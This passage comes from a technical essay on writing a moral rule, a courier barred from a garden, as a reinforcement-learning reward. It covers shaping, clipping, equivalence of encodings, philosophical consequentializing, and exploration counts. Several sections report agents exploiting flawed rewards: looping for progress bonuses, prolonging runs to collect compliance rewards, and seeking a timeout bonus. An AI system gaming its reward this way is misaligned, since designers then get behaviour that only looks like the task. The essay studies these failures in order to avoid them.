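| Second street square to door | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Return by the garden** | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| **Return by the street** | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 |

After clipping, the street is still best under A and C, but the garden is now best under B. B contains the rule only as a lower fee for delivery from the garden, 1.111 instead of 10, and clipping reduces both fees to 1.

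The designer can avoid this by dividing every reward by 10, which brings all three encodings into the range and keeps the best policy. The designer can also clip the original rewards before shaping them. Shaping then preserves the best policy for the clipped rewards, but the designer still has to check that clipping hasn't changed which policy is best.

Many programs divide rewards by a running estimate of their scale. Dividing by a constant would be harmless, but this estimate changes during training, so the learner sees the same reward at different sizes at different times. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used such a program and say the shaping identity holds only approximately in their experiments. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the task and shaping rewards separately, and perhaps normalising them separately too.

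### Bonuses that resemble shaping

Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent rode in circles because its reward resembled shaping but lacked the deduction for moving away from the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much that deduction matters by using the straight-line potential and giving the agent a bonus of $\max(0, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s))$, which rewards progress but doesn't penalise retreat. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares then has a discounted value of up to about 2, comparable to reaching the goal. The agent learned neither of the two tasks in any of 20 runs, and the trained agents looped in almost every test. When the proper shaping formula was used with the same potential, the agent learned in 17 of 20 runs.

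A high shaped reward with little success at the task is a warning sign. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes an automatic check that flags an average shaped reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20 percent, though this is a rule of thumb and can raise false alarms.

With a moral rule, the corresponding mistake is to reward the agent for complying. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) studies the restraining bolt, a method that adds a reward whenever the agent's history satisfies a logical formula. A norm such as "at a tree, do not take wood" counts as satisfied at every step without a violation, even when no tree is nearby. In the experiments, agents prolonged their runs to collect more of these rewards and got stuck in cycles.

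They work through a case with a merchant who earns 50 for gathering a resource and 100 for unloading it at the market. The merchant receives $r$ for every step that complies with the ban on taking wood, and starts in a dangerous area, under attack by bandits. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, $r$ has to satisfy two requirements:

- The merchant must do better by leaving the wood alone. Taking it forfeits one payment of $r$ but earns 50 at the tree and another 100 at the market six steps later, so $r$ must exceed $50 + 100\gamma^6 = 103.14$.
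- The merchant must do better by finishing the job than by staying in the dangerous area. Staying means 15 hopeless attempts to escape, each earning $r$, followed by a penalty of 50. Finishing takes only ten steps, so $r$ must be below 59.99.

No value of $r$ satisfies both. If the merchant instead loses $r$ for taking wood and receives nothing for complying, obedience still requires $r$ above 103.14. The upper limit disappears, because staying in the dangerous area no longer earns anything. Neufeld and colleagues therefore punish violations instead of rewarding compliance.

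Rewarding every compliant step with $r$ is the same as penalising every violation by $r$ and then adding $r$ to the reward at every step. In a task that ends, that added constant favours longer runs. If the courier received 8 for each step that doesn't enter the garden, instead of the penalty, the street route would return 29.78 and waiting at the gate forever would return 80.

In the original logical framework, an agent that commits one violation stays in violation permanently, so Neufeld and colleagues reset the record after each violation. Without the reset, a merchant forced through one dangerous area would incur no further penalty for entering another. They also encode exceptions as bonuses. Taking wood incurs a penalty of 100, but a merchant who has none yet receives a bonus of 100 in the same step. This bonus is harmless because the merchant can never receive it without also incurring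 the penalty. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) apply the violation penalties to agents with neural networks and search for suitable penalty sizes by experiment.

### Paying a bonus back

Sometimes a designer wants a bonus that doesn't come from a potential, such as a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) makes such bonuses safe by deducting them later. The follow-up, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), allows more flexible deductions. When the agent earns a bonus $F_i$ at step $i$, the program deducts $F_i/\gamma^{\,t-i}$ at a later step $t$. The division makes up for the discounting, so the bonus and the deduction cancel exactly in the return. The program may also spread the deduction over several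 steps.

If the courier receives a bonus of 2 for turning into the street, the deduction that cancels it on delivery, two steps later, is $2/0.81 = 2.47$. The street route then returns $2 + 0.81 \times (10 - 2.47) = 8.1$, the same as without the bonus.

This repair suits a bonus that guides exploration, but not one that expresses the moral rule itself, because the repair restores the policy that was best without the bonus. Without the trespass penalty, the garden route returns 9 and the street route 8.1. A single bonus of 2 for the street, never repaid, raises the street route to 10.1 and makes obedience best. If the courier has to repay the bonus, the street route returns 8.1 again and the best policy is to trespass.

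Bahrpeyma sets out several assumptions that the repair also depends on. The run has to end, because a courier who paced the street forever would never have any bonuses deducted. The program must finish making deductions by the last step, and it can deduct only bonuses the agent has already received. The original method deducts one lump sum at the end, based on the total bonus expected at the start. It therefore assumes that the discounted total bonus doesn't depend on what the agent does, which is hard to satisfy when the bonus is meant to encourage some actions over others.

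A deduction that cancels an earlier bonus can also be very large if it comes late. In a run of 324 steps with $\gamma$ at 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step takes a deduction of about 26 at the end. If the program clips rewards at −1, the agent keeps nearly all of the bonus.

Bahrpeyma also describes a later method from Forbes and colleagues that replaces the assumptions about endings and totals with the assumption that training settles on a stable policy. It uses the learner's value estimates to adjust the bonus at each step, so that an action that is worse for the task never ranks above a better one. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, this method kept the benefit of the curiosity bonus, while the earlier repairs did no better than exploration without a bonus.

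## Deciding what it takes for two encodings to be the same rule

Encodings A, B and C give every policy the same return. Penalties of 8 and 100 give the same best policy but differ on some of the others. Both cases could be called equivalence, so a designer who wants to swap one encoding for another has to specify what stays the same.

Skalse and colleagues approached this problem from the opposite direction, by studying programs that infer a reward function from data, such as an expert's demonstrations. Many reward functions usually fit the same data, so for each thing one can compute from a reward function, they worked out which changes to the rewards leave it unchanged. They left open one important case, the ordering of all policies, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) covers.

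### Four standards of sameness

Under the strictest standard, each action in each state must have the same expected reward in both encodings. The designer can still move reward between an action's possible outcomes, provided the average doesn't change. Suppose the garden's owner is at the window half the time, and the resulting state records whether she saw the courier come in. One encoding deducts 8 for every entry. Another deducts 16 for an entry she sees and nothing for an entry she misses. Entering has an expected reward of −8 either way, so in this environment the Q-values and every policy's expected return are the same under both. But the second encoding reads like a rule against getting caught, and it would deduct nothing for entering if the owner went on holiday.

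A looser standard is that both encodings lead to the same soft policy, which takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one. In the version that Skalse and colleagues call Boltzmann-rational, the probability of an action is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes the agent favour the best action more strongly. Shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from every Q-value in the state. That divides the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, $\exp(\beta\Phi(s))$, so the probabilities don't change. Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping and moving reward between outcomes are the only changes that preserve this policy. The same holds for maximum-entropy learners, whose objective includes a bonus for keeping their choices random.

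Rescaling all the rewards does change the soft policy. Dividing every reward by 10, the earlier remedy for clipping, leaves the best policy unchanged but shrinks the gap between the two routes from 7.1 to 0.71. With $\beta$ at 1, a soft courier then trespasses on 33 percent of its trips instead of about one in 1,200. The designer would have to raise $\beta$ to 10 to undo this.

If only the ranking of policies matters, the designer may scale the rewards, as well as shape them and move reward between outcomes, but may not change them in any other way. Skalse and Abate add that if two encodings rank the policies the same way for one distribution of starting states, they do so for every other.

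The loosest standard is that the two encodings have the same optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues describe every change that meets it. The designer picks any number $\Psi(s)$ for each state, which becomes the state's new value, and may then choose any new rewards $R_2$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and for no others. Suppose the designer keeps the courier's old values, 8.1 at the gate and 10 in the garden. The reward for entering the garden must then be below $8.1 - 0.9 \times 10 = -0.9$, and any number below that will do. This is the earlier result that every penalty above 0.9 makes the street the best route.

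| What the two encodings share | Changes that preserve it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward of each action | Moving reward between an action's outcomes | 8 for every entry, or 16 for every entry the owner sees |
| Soft policy | The same, plus shaping | A, B and C |
| Ordering of all policies | The same, plus positive scaling | A, and A with every reward doubled |
| Optimal policies | Any change that satisfies the inequality above | Penalties of 8 and 10 |

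Encodings that meet one of these standards also meet every looser one below it in the table.

### A courier who can go home

With only two routes, the loosest standard looks better than it is, because the courier's policies have the same ranking under every penalty above 0.9. Under any such penalty, the expected return of a courier that trespasses with probability $p$ falls linearly as $p$ rises.

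Now let the courier give up at the gate and go home with the parcel undelivered, for a reward of 0. Compare a penalty of 8 with a penalty of 10:

| | Penalty 8 | Penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Street | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Garden | 1 | −1 |
| Home | 0 | 0 |

The street is the best route under both encodings. But trespassing is better than failing to deliver when the penalty is 8, and worse when it is 10. The first encoding expresses something like "use the street if you can", and the second "stay out of the garden even if the parcel goes undelivered". A courier that has learned to use the street and always takes the best route behaves the same under both, so the difference shows only in a courier that hasn't learned to use the street yet.

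The Q-learner from before starts with all entries at zero and uses a step size of 0.5. After six trips through the garden and two by the street, its entry for taking the street from the gate is still 0, because the delivery reward takes three street trips to reach that entry. With a penalty of 8, the garden's entry has just risen to 0.14, so the courier trespasses. With a penalty of 10, the garden's entry is −1.83, so the courier either goes home or tries the street again.

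Two penalties can rank the three options in the same order and still rank mixtures of them differently. Penalties of 10 and 12 both put the street first, home second and the garden last. But if a courier takes the garden on 80 percent of its trips and the street on the rest, its expected return is 0.82 with a penalty of 10, which is better than always going home, and −0.78 with a penalty of 12, which is worse. The ordering of all policies thus fixes how much trespass a delivery is worth, and a designer who wants to preserve it has much less freedom than one who only wants the street to rank first.

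Skalse and Abate prove that every environment, not just the courier's, has reward functions that share the same optimal policies but rank policies differently, except when the environment has a single state and only two actions. They expect the rankings to differ greatly in typical cases.

All four standards also depend on the transitions, and all but the strictest depend on the discount factor. With $\gamma$ at 0.5 instead of 0.9, the garden route returns −3 under encoding A and 0.56 under encoding B, so trespassing now has a higher return than going home under B but not under A. Skalse and Abate prove that, in any environment where actions affect what happens next, two encodings can share a soft policy at one discount factor and have different best policies at another, however close the two factors are. The designer can guard against this by recomputing the shaping for the new discount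 factor, but this requires a record of the potential.

### Turning a duty into a ranking of outcomes

Moral philosophers have long argued about a similar kind of rewriting. Act-consequentialism is the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when their outcomes are best, and "the courier may not cross the garden" looks like one of their rules. But a designer who writes this rule as a penalty turns it into a ranking of outcomes, with those that include a trespass moved down.

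Philosophers call this move consequentializing. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) takes whatever the original theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right and treats it as relevant to how outcomes rank instead. He argues that this method works for any plausible non-consequentialist theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, also by Portmore, applies it to the view that acts are right when they accord with God's will, and that God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. The consequentialist counterpart ranks outcomes in which the agent breaks no commandment above those in which the agent breaks one, so lying is wrong on both theories.

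The recipe depends on defining an outcome broadly, as everything that would be true if the agent acted, including the act itself. A reward function is just as broad, because it can assign a number to the action as well as to the state that follows. The most mechanical version of the recipe ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. If such a ranking exists, it gives the same verdicts as the original theory.

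These verdicts have to match in every possible world, which is a much stricter requirement than sharing an optimal policy in one environment. Penalties of 8 and 10 fail the test because they give opposite verdicts in a world where roadworks have closed the street. Encodings A, B and C pass it, at least for a fixed discount factor, because shaping preserves the best policy whatever the transitions. The closest formal match is a standard that Skalse and Abate define without reference to any environment. It requires two rewards to give the same preferences between all gambles over courses of action, which only shaping and positive scaling preserve.

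Philosophers disagree about what follows from a successful translation. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder separates three arguments that earlier writers had treated as one.

- Portmore argues that consequentialism has an appealing core, roughly that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome, while its best-known version, utilitarianism, gives repugnant verdicts. A consequentialized theory keeps the appealing core and replaces the verdicts with better ones, so we should prefer it to the original.
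- Jamie Dreier concluded in 1993 that "every moral view is consequentialist". In 2011 he added that a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are notational variants, like a temperature in Celsius and the same temperature in Fahrenheit. On this view the two sides were never really disagreeing.
- Others translate for convenience. Seth Lazar does it so that he can apply decision theory, with its probabilities and expected values, to duties. This commits nobody to consequentialism.

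Schroeder points out that the first two arguments can't both be right. If the two theories are the same theory, neither can be more appealing than the other.

Writing a moral rule as a reward is closest to Lazar's project, since the designer wants a form that a learning algorithm can use. If the designer then treats two encodings as interchangeable because they give the same verdicts, the project becomes more like Dreier's.

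### Theories that resist the translation

Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that some theories can't be consequentialized. His main case is a dilemma in which everything the agent can do is wrong. Suppose the courier has promised to deliver today, but the street is closed, so the courier must either break the promise or trespass. On some theories, both are wrong. But if outcomes are ranked from best to worst, at least one option has an outcome that no alternative outranks, and consequentialism permits that option.

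The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two replies. Dreier argues that a theory with such dilemmas is implausible, so nobody needs to match it. Martin Peterson suggests that the ranking could be circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that every option is outranked by another. Brown denies that a consequentialist may rank outcomes this way. A designer certainly can't, because returns are numbers, and numbers can't be ranked in a circle. The designer could still judge wrongness by the penalty instead of the total return, so that the courier takes the least bad option and the program logs a violation. But that verdict then comes from a separate record of the rule, and shaping can erase the penalty from the rewards, as encoding B did.

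Absolute prohibitions cause a different problem. Schroeder notes that a consequentializer would have to give a forbidden act infinite disvalue. In the courier's small world, a large finite penalty is enough to make the best policy obey the rule, but no finite penalty ranks every policy correctly. With a penalty of 1,000, a courier that trespasses once in 200 trips and otherwise uses the street has an expected return of 3.1, which is higher than that of a courier that always goes home. Under an absolute rule, the courier that always goes home should rank higher because it never trespasses.

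Whose violations count also matters. According to common sense, Abe may not break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, although two broken promises are worse than one. Consequentializers account for this by giving each agent a separate ranking of outcomes, in which the agent's own wrongs count for more. A designer can do the same. Suppose the courier could keep two other couriers out of the garden by stepping in and locking a gate. If the reward deducts 8 for anyone's entry, stepping in reduces the total deduction from 16 to 8. If it deducts 8 only for the courier's own entries, the courier has no reason to step in.

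In the harder case, the courier can prevent its own later violations. Many deontologists think it wrong to commit one violation now even to avoid committing several later. Schroeder observes that to match this view, the ranking must count a wrong now as many times worse than the same wrong by the same person later. An ordinary penalty doesn't do this. If a trespass now is the only way to avoid two at the next step, the courier compares a loss of 8 with a discounted loss of $0.9 \times 16 = 14.4$ and trespasses. A discount factor below 0.5 would reverse the comparison, but it would also make the courier short-sighted about everything else.

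Morality also permits some acts without requiring them. You may take your last aspirin for your own bad headache or give it to a stranger with a mild one. With a single ranking, both acts can be permissible only if they tie exactly. Some consequentialists use two rankings, one for everybody's good and one for the good of others, and permit any act that no alternative beats on both. A standard reward function supplies only one ranking, so the designer would have to make the two acts tie, and even a tiny change to one act's reward would break the tie.

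Paul Hurley goes further than Brown and argues that even Kantian and Aristotelian ethics resist the translation, because it can leave out features that decide whether an act is right. Schroeder's example is the principle on which an agent acts, which may be what matters morally for a Kantian. Two people can do the same thing on different principles. The courier's reward depends on where the courier is, what it does and where it ends up, so the reward can't depend on the courier's reasons unless the designer can put them into the state.

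These objections don't refute consequentializing as a philosophical claim, since its defenders can use infinite values, separate rankings for each agent and pairs of rankings. The objections are stronger against the assumption that a reward function can always represent the same moral rules. A reward function adds up ordinary numbers at a fixed discount, so it can express less than the philosophical version can.

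### Equal verdicts and unequal reasons

Even if the translation succeeds completely, Schroeder's main objection to Dreier still applies. Moral theories, Schroeder argues, are also meant to explain why acts are right or wrong. A Kantian and a consequentialist may agree about every act, but the Kantian thinks an act is right because it respects people, while the consequentialist thinks it is right because it has the best outcome. In the first half of the twentieth century, E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross similarly argued that if broken promises are bad, they are bad because breaking promises is wrong, so the consequentialist has the explanation backwards.

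Franz Dietrich and Christian List formalized this idea in 2017. They represent a moral theory by which properties matter in each choice and how those properties weigh against one another. Two theories can differ in both respects and still permit exactly the same acts.

Dreier's answer starts from his suspicion that we understand a good outcome only as the one to choose. Suppose one person says that equality makes an outcome good, and another says that equality isn't good but does make it right to bring the outcome about. If equality plays the same part in both views, they disagree only about the word "good". Schroeder accepts this about equality but not about every theory. Robert Nozick once sketched a view on which we should maximize happiness, subject to strict limits on what we may do to people. Happiness comes in degrees and one person's can be traded against another's, whereas the limits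 only sort acts into permitted and forbidden. Schroeder thinks a theorist who applies "goodness" to happiness but not to the limits is marking a real difference.

The courier's rewards began with the same kind of division. The delivery fee measures something that comes in degrees and can be traded off, while the garden rule is either kept or broken. Once the two are added together and shaped, as in encoding B, all the verdicts stay the same, but no one could tell from B alone which part was the task and which was the rule.

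Portmore defends the consequentialist explanation in another way. He thinks that reasons to act come from reasons to prefer one outcome to another, and that his opponents have the order backwards. He denies that this makes the victim irrelevant. Respect for a person can explain why you should prefer not to use them, and that preference can explain why using them is wrong. In *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, he therefore rejects the textbook division that treats deontology and act-consequentialism as mutually exclusive. His reply seems fair as far as it goes, but he concedes that explanations matter, so it does not help Dreier.

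Schroeder's objection to Dreier seems the stronger side of this argument, and it also matters in practice. Suppose an ambulance crew asks the courier to carry a bandage across the garden to an injured child. The encoding has no state for this, so the designer has to extend it. If the rule exists to protect the flower beds, the exception is easy to make. If it exists because the owner may decide who comes in, the designer has to ask whether she would consent. The designer can't work out which purpose applies from the −8, because it fits both. Knoks and Slavkovik similarly complain that trained agents can't justify an act except by the uninformative "it maximized the reward". They also distinguish a right act from a fitting response. Giving to a medical charity because people are dying is a fitting response, but giving the same sum because most doctors have brown eyes is not.

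### Same theory or same conduct

Two encodings can state the same theory without training the same conduct, and the reverse is also possible. The designer who cares about flower beds and the designer who cares about consent may write identical reward functions, and their agents will then learn identically. Encodings A, B and C agree on every verdict at the discount factor they were built for, and any reason for one would support the others equally well, but they leave a Q-learner with different estimates after its first two trips.

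There are two good reasons not to treat that difference in learning as evidence that A, B and C are different rules. The first is that conduct during training depends on the learner as well as the reward. A Q-learner and a policy-gradient learner trained on encoding A will make different mistakes on the way to the street, and so will two copies of the same learner with different random choices. If conduct in training determined the rule, encoding A alone would stand for many different rules.

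The other reason is specific to shaping. Shaping a Q-learner's rewards amounts to changing its initial Q-values, so the designer could reproduce any effect of encoding C on the courier's learning by using encoding A with a different initial table. Nobody would call that table part of a moral theory, since it affects how long the courier takes to learn the rule but not what the rule is. Dreier could therefore accept every result about learning speed and still hold that the encodings are notational variants, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures even if a child might learn to judge bathwater faster in Celsius.

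Some learning results reveal a difference in the rule. The half-trained courier trespassed with a penalty of 8 but not with a penalty of 10. Those penalties express different rules because trespassing returns 1 with the first and −1 with the second, while going home returns 0 with both. Training brought the courier to a point where this difference affected its behavior, but a designer can find such differences without training anything, by comparing how the two encodings rank the possible behaviors by return.

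The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a harder case, a puzzle by Frank Jackson, against Dreier. Wonderful things will happen if I raise both arms, and dreadful things if I raise only the left. Raising neither is all right. I am free to raise both, but if I raise the left, I won't in fact raise the right. Some philosophers say I ought to raise my left arm, because that is part of the best thing I can do. Others say I ought not to, because dreadful things will actually follow. They rank the outcomes the same way but disagree about what I ought to do, so a ranking of outcomes is not a complete theory.

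Learning algorithms differ in a similar way. Suppose the courier has a habit of pacing up and down once it reaches the street, so it never delivers. Q-learning values the turn into the street by the best continuation, which makes it worth 8.1, more than the garden's 1. A policy-gradient learner values the turn by the return that actually follows, which is 0, so for now the garden looks better. The choice of algorithm therefore settles some of what philosophers expect a theory to settle. This still gives no reason to think that A, B and C differ, because with any one of these algorithms the designer faces the same choice under all three. The two ways of valuing the turn also agree once the courier loses its habit.

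The form of a theory can also affect how people act, even when its content stays the same. Schroeder's example is cost-effectiveness analysis, which health economists use to compare treatments. The method can take account of who receives the benefits, and many health economists agree that this matters, but in its simplest form, which is the default, it just adds the benefits up. When Christopher Murray described the design of a standard measure of disease burden in 1996, he cited evidence that most people care about distribution, but left it out because the evidence was conflicting and the basis for the concern was contentious. Schroeder thinks decision-makers who relied on such analyses have probably paid too little attention to distribution as a result.

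A designer who agrees with Dreier that A, B and C are a single rule in different notation still has to find out under which of them the courier goes through the garden most often while it learns, because those trips affect the garden's owner whether A, B and C are one theory or three.

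## Predicting how the encoding steers exploration

A designer can often work out those trips before training starts. For a courier that learns with a table of Q-values, potential-based shaping has the same effect as different starting values. To predict how B will steer the courier, the designer only has to work out which starting Q-values would have the same effect as B.

### Shaping as a starting opinion

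Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners. The first receives shaped rewards and keeps a table $Q$. The second receives the original rewards and keeps a table $Q'$, which starts out higher by the potential of each state:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)$$

Give both learners the same experiences and the same step size, and suppose this relation still holds when each of them takes action $a$ from $s$ to $s'$. The second learner corrects its entry in proportion to

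$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q'(s',a') - Q'(s,a) = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

The potential of $s'$ is the same for every action there, so it can be moved outside the maximum. The right-hand side is the first learner's correction, including the shaping reward. Both entries therefore change by the same amount, the difference between the tables stays at $\Phi(s)$, and the same argument applies at the next step.

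The two learners also make the same choices if their rule for choosing depends only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. Picking the action with the highest Q-value, epsilon-greedy exploration and Boltzmann exploration all work this way. The choices can differ under a rule that picks each action with probability proportional to its Q-value. With Q-values of 2 and 1, this rule would pick the first action 67 percent of the time, but only 53 percent with 8 added to both.

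A courier that learns from encoding A's rewards but starts with a value of 8.889 for the garden therefore makes the same choices as a courier that learns from encoding B with all values starting at zero. Encoding C is equivalent to encoding A with starting values of 9 and 10 for the two street squares.

Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and to other methods that update an estimate using the next one. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the equivalence fails if the potential changes during training, even when the best policy stays the same. The proof also doesn't cover neural networks. A designer can't easily set a network's starting value for one state alone, and training on one state shifts the values of others, so the value the network gives the garden may have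 changed before the courier first gets there.

### Counting trespasses under A and B

The count assumes that all Q-values start at zero and that the step size is 1, so each new estimate replaces the old one. It also assumes that the courier explores with $\epsilon = 0.1$, so it takes the worse-looking route on 5 percent of trips. If the two routes look equally good, the courier prefers the garden, which is shorter.

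Under A, the first trip goes through the garden. The garden's entry at the gate drops to −8, and the entry for delivering from the garden rises to 10. The street's entry at the gate is still 0, so the courier prefers the street. After three street trips, the delivery reward has propagated back to the gate and raised the street's entry there to 8.1, and the garden's entry stays below it from then on. About 86 percent of the time, the courier has trespassed exactly once by then.

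In the remaining cases, the courier wanders into the garden again before the third street trip. Its learned value for delivering from there is already 10, so the garden's entry at the gate becomes $-8 + 0.9 \times 10 = 1$. The street's entry is still 0, so the courier goes back to trespassing. These unlucky runs are long and raise the average to 6.5 trespasses.

Under B, the first crossing changes nothing at the gate, because entering the garden has a reward of 0. The second crossing raises the garden's entry to $0.9 \times 1.111 = 1$. The street's entry can't rise until the third street trip, and the courier takes the street on only 5 percent of trips. The average number of trespasses before the third street trip is

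$$3 \times \frac{0.95}{0.05} = 57.$$

Once the street's entry reaches 8.1, both couriers behave alike and trespass only when they explore.

These numbers depend on the assumptions. If the courier settles ties by tossing a coin, the averages fall to 4.6 under A and 29 under B. With the step size of 0.5 from the earlier examples, the average under B is still 57, but under A it falls to about 1.2 because it now takes six crossings for the garden to look profitable. Lowering $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.02, which might seem more cautious, raises the count under B to 297 because the courier discovers the street even more slowly.

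Oddly, the courier starts out better informed under B. The garden is worth 10 once the courier is in it, and B's starting value of 8.889 is much closer to that than A's 0. A's empty table understates the value of what lies beyond the garden, which keeps the courier out. A potential that is accurate for the forbidden route but leaves out the permitted one is worse than no potential. Correct starting values for every state would do better than either, with a single trespass.

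### Charging for every step

The courier under B is slow to find the street because nothing distinguishes the street until a delivery reward has propagated back to it. In larger problems, this delay can make learning impractical. On a street of 20 squares, for example, one action might move the courier forward and the other send it back to the gate. If the only reward is at the door and every entry starts at zero, every entry stays at zero until the first delivery, so the courier can only guess. It needs about 2.1 million steps on average to guess right 20 times in a row.

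Earlier researchers had concluded that learners without prior knowledge face at least exponential search times in problems like this, unless the designer augments the learning method. Koenig and Simmons proved in 1996 that the designer can avoid this with a small change, by either penalizing every action or changing the initial values. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, they assume that actions are deterministic, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent always picks the action with the highest value in a table that starts at zero. With a reward of −1 per step, this agent reaches a goal in a number of steps that grows at most as $n^3$, where $n$ is the number of states.

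Penalizing each action encourages exploration because the estimated value of every action the agent tries drops below zero, while untried actions stay at zero. The agent therefore favours actions it has not tried. In a problem with $n$ states, no method that starts without knowing what its actions do can improve on the order of $n^3$ steps in the worst case. Koenig and Simmons construct a problem in which any such method may need $n^3/6 - n/6$ steps, or 1,330 for 20 states. A learner that also records where its actions lead can do much better in some problems, but not in this one.

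Their two remedies are closely related. Giving every state except the goal the same potential turns a goal reward into a step penalty, apart from scaling. By Wiewiora's result, it is also equivalent to starting the agent with a table of high values. Each action such an agent tries turns out worse than its starting value, so the agent lowers its estimate and tries something else.

The same device helps the courier. Add 10 to the potential of every state except the door. Every step that doesn't reach the door now has 1 less reward, and delivery has 10 less. The table gives the average number of trespasses before the street's entry at the gate overtakes the garden's for good, with the same learner as before:

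| Encoding | Original | With 10 added to the potentials |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 1 |
| B | 57 | 2 |
| C | 1.9 | 1 |

Under B with the added potential, the first crossing sets the garden's entry at the gate to −1. The courier then tries the street, whose entry also becomes −1, and crosses the garden once more. By then it has learned that delivery from the garden gives a reward of −8.889, so the garden's entry falls to −9 and stays there. The street's entry never falls below −1.9.

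These bounds describe the worst case, where every wrong move sends the courier back to the gate, and few real streets work that way. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) repeats the exponential result for Boltzmann exploration and calls such training times unacceptable in real applications. Yet *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) notes that practical systems often explore at random anyway, and tries to explain why this works.

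High starting values can also cause moral harm that the search bounds don't measure. An agent with high starting values tries actions because it has not tried them yet, including forbidden ones. In the courier's world, this means it crosses one garden once or twice. In a town with 500 private gardens, the same courier might have to enter every one to lower its estimate of that garden's value. A penalty doesn't prevent the first visit, because a tabular learner's estimates don't reflect a penalty until the learner has received it.

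### Matching the potential to the starting values

Müller and Kudenko ask when a shaping reward has the effect that the designer wants on the agent's first visit to a state. Let every Q-value start at $Q_{\text{init}}$, and let $R'$ be the shaped reward for a transition. The first update moves the entry towards $R' + \gamma Q_{\text{init}}$, so the entry rises if

$$R'(s,a,s') > (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}}$$

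and falls if the inequality points the other way. A step towards higher potential should therefore have a shaped reward above this threshold, and a step back should have one below it.

For a courier whose table starts at zero, the threshold is 0. Under A, entering the garden has a reward of −8, so the first crossing lowers the garden's value in the table. Under B, the reward is 0, so the first crossing leaves the table unchanged. Under C, the first step onto the street has a reward of 8.1, which makes the street attractive at once. A designer can check any encoding this way by comparing the reward for each forbidden act with the threshold. The check covers only the first visit, so even under A, which passes, a second crossing can still make the garden look profitable.

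Even a perfect potential can fail if the agent's initial Q-values don't suit it. Müller and Kudenko trained a Q-learner on a 25-by-25 grid and used the true value of each state as the potential, so the shaped reward was zero for every optimal action and negative for all others. When the Q-values started at zero, the agent learned quickly, though its performance took a while to settle. When they started at 1 or −1, it did not learn the task within 100,000 steps. With Q-values starting at 1, the agent has to try every action, perhaps several times, before it can identify the best one. With Q-values starting at −1, a poor action's Q-value can rise after the agent tries it, so the agent keeps repeating it. Starting just below zero worked best, because the Q-value of the first optimal action the agent tries then rises above all the others.

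Setting the starting values is awkward with a neural network, so they change the potential instead. They add the same amount, $b/(\gamma-1)$, to the potential of every state that doesn't end the run, which adds $b$ to every reward except the last. The shift that removes the mismatch is

$$b = (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}} - r,$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward per step. Stretching the potential can't do the same job. If its values spread too widely, the agent either loses its incentive to enter the goal or gains one to end the run somewhere else.

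They tested the shift on a grid with runs of at most 250 steps, using distance to the goal as the potential. They tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1. When only the goal gave a reward, the agent learned the best policy within 250,000 steps if the shift matched the starting value. Otherwise, its performance did not improve.

When the reward was −1 per step, again only the matched shift sped up learning, but in some runs the agent learned very quickly and in others it never learned. With $\gamma$ at 0.95 and Q-values starting at zero, the matched shift lowers the potential of every ordinary state by 20. Any transition that ends an episode, including running out of time, then has a bonus of 20. The unsuccessful agents kept returning to a square where the time limit had once stopped them.

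This seems to contradict Koenig and Simmons, who found that step penalties make search tractable, because the matched shift cancels the penalty. The difference lies in how well the potential guides the agent. On the grid, distance to the goal is a perfect guide, so an agent that follows it doesn't need to try everything, and a search time of order $n^3$ is slow when $n$ is in the hundreds. Encoding B's potential, however, directs the courier into the garden. The formula gives a shift of 0 for the courier, which leaves B at 57 trespasses, while the unmatched shift that imposes a penalty of 1 per step reduces them to two. A designer who trusts the potential should match it to the starting values. Otherwise, the designer should keep some pressure on the agent to look elsewhere.

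The idea carries over roughly to neural networks. Müller and Kudenko trained deep Q-networks on two standard control tasks, with ten runs for each setting. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and receives 1 for every step it keeps the pole up, so the matched shift is about −1. Shifts of zero or below led to faster learning and a better policy than no shaping, while positive shifts left the agent almost unable to balance the pole. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the agent receives −1 per step, so the matched shift is about 1. Only shifts of 0 and 1 solved the task reliably, and 1 gave the best policies. The trend agrees with the theory, but in Cart Pole the results differed little between the shifts that worked, and the agent could already learn that task well without shaping.

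### How far ahead the learner has to look

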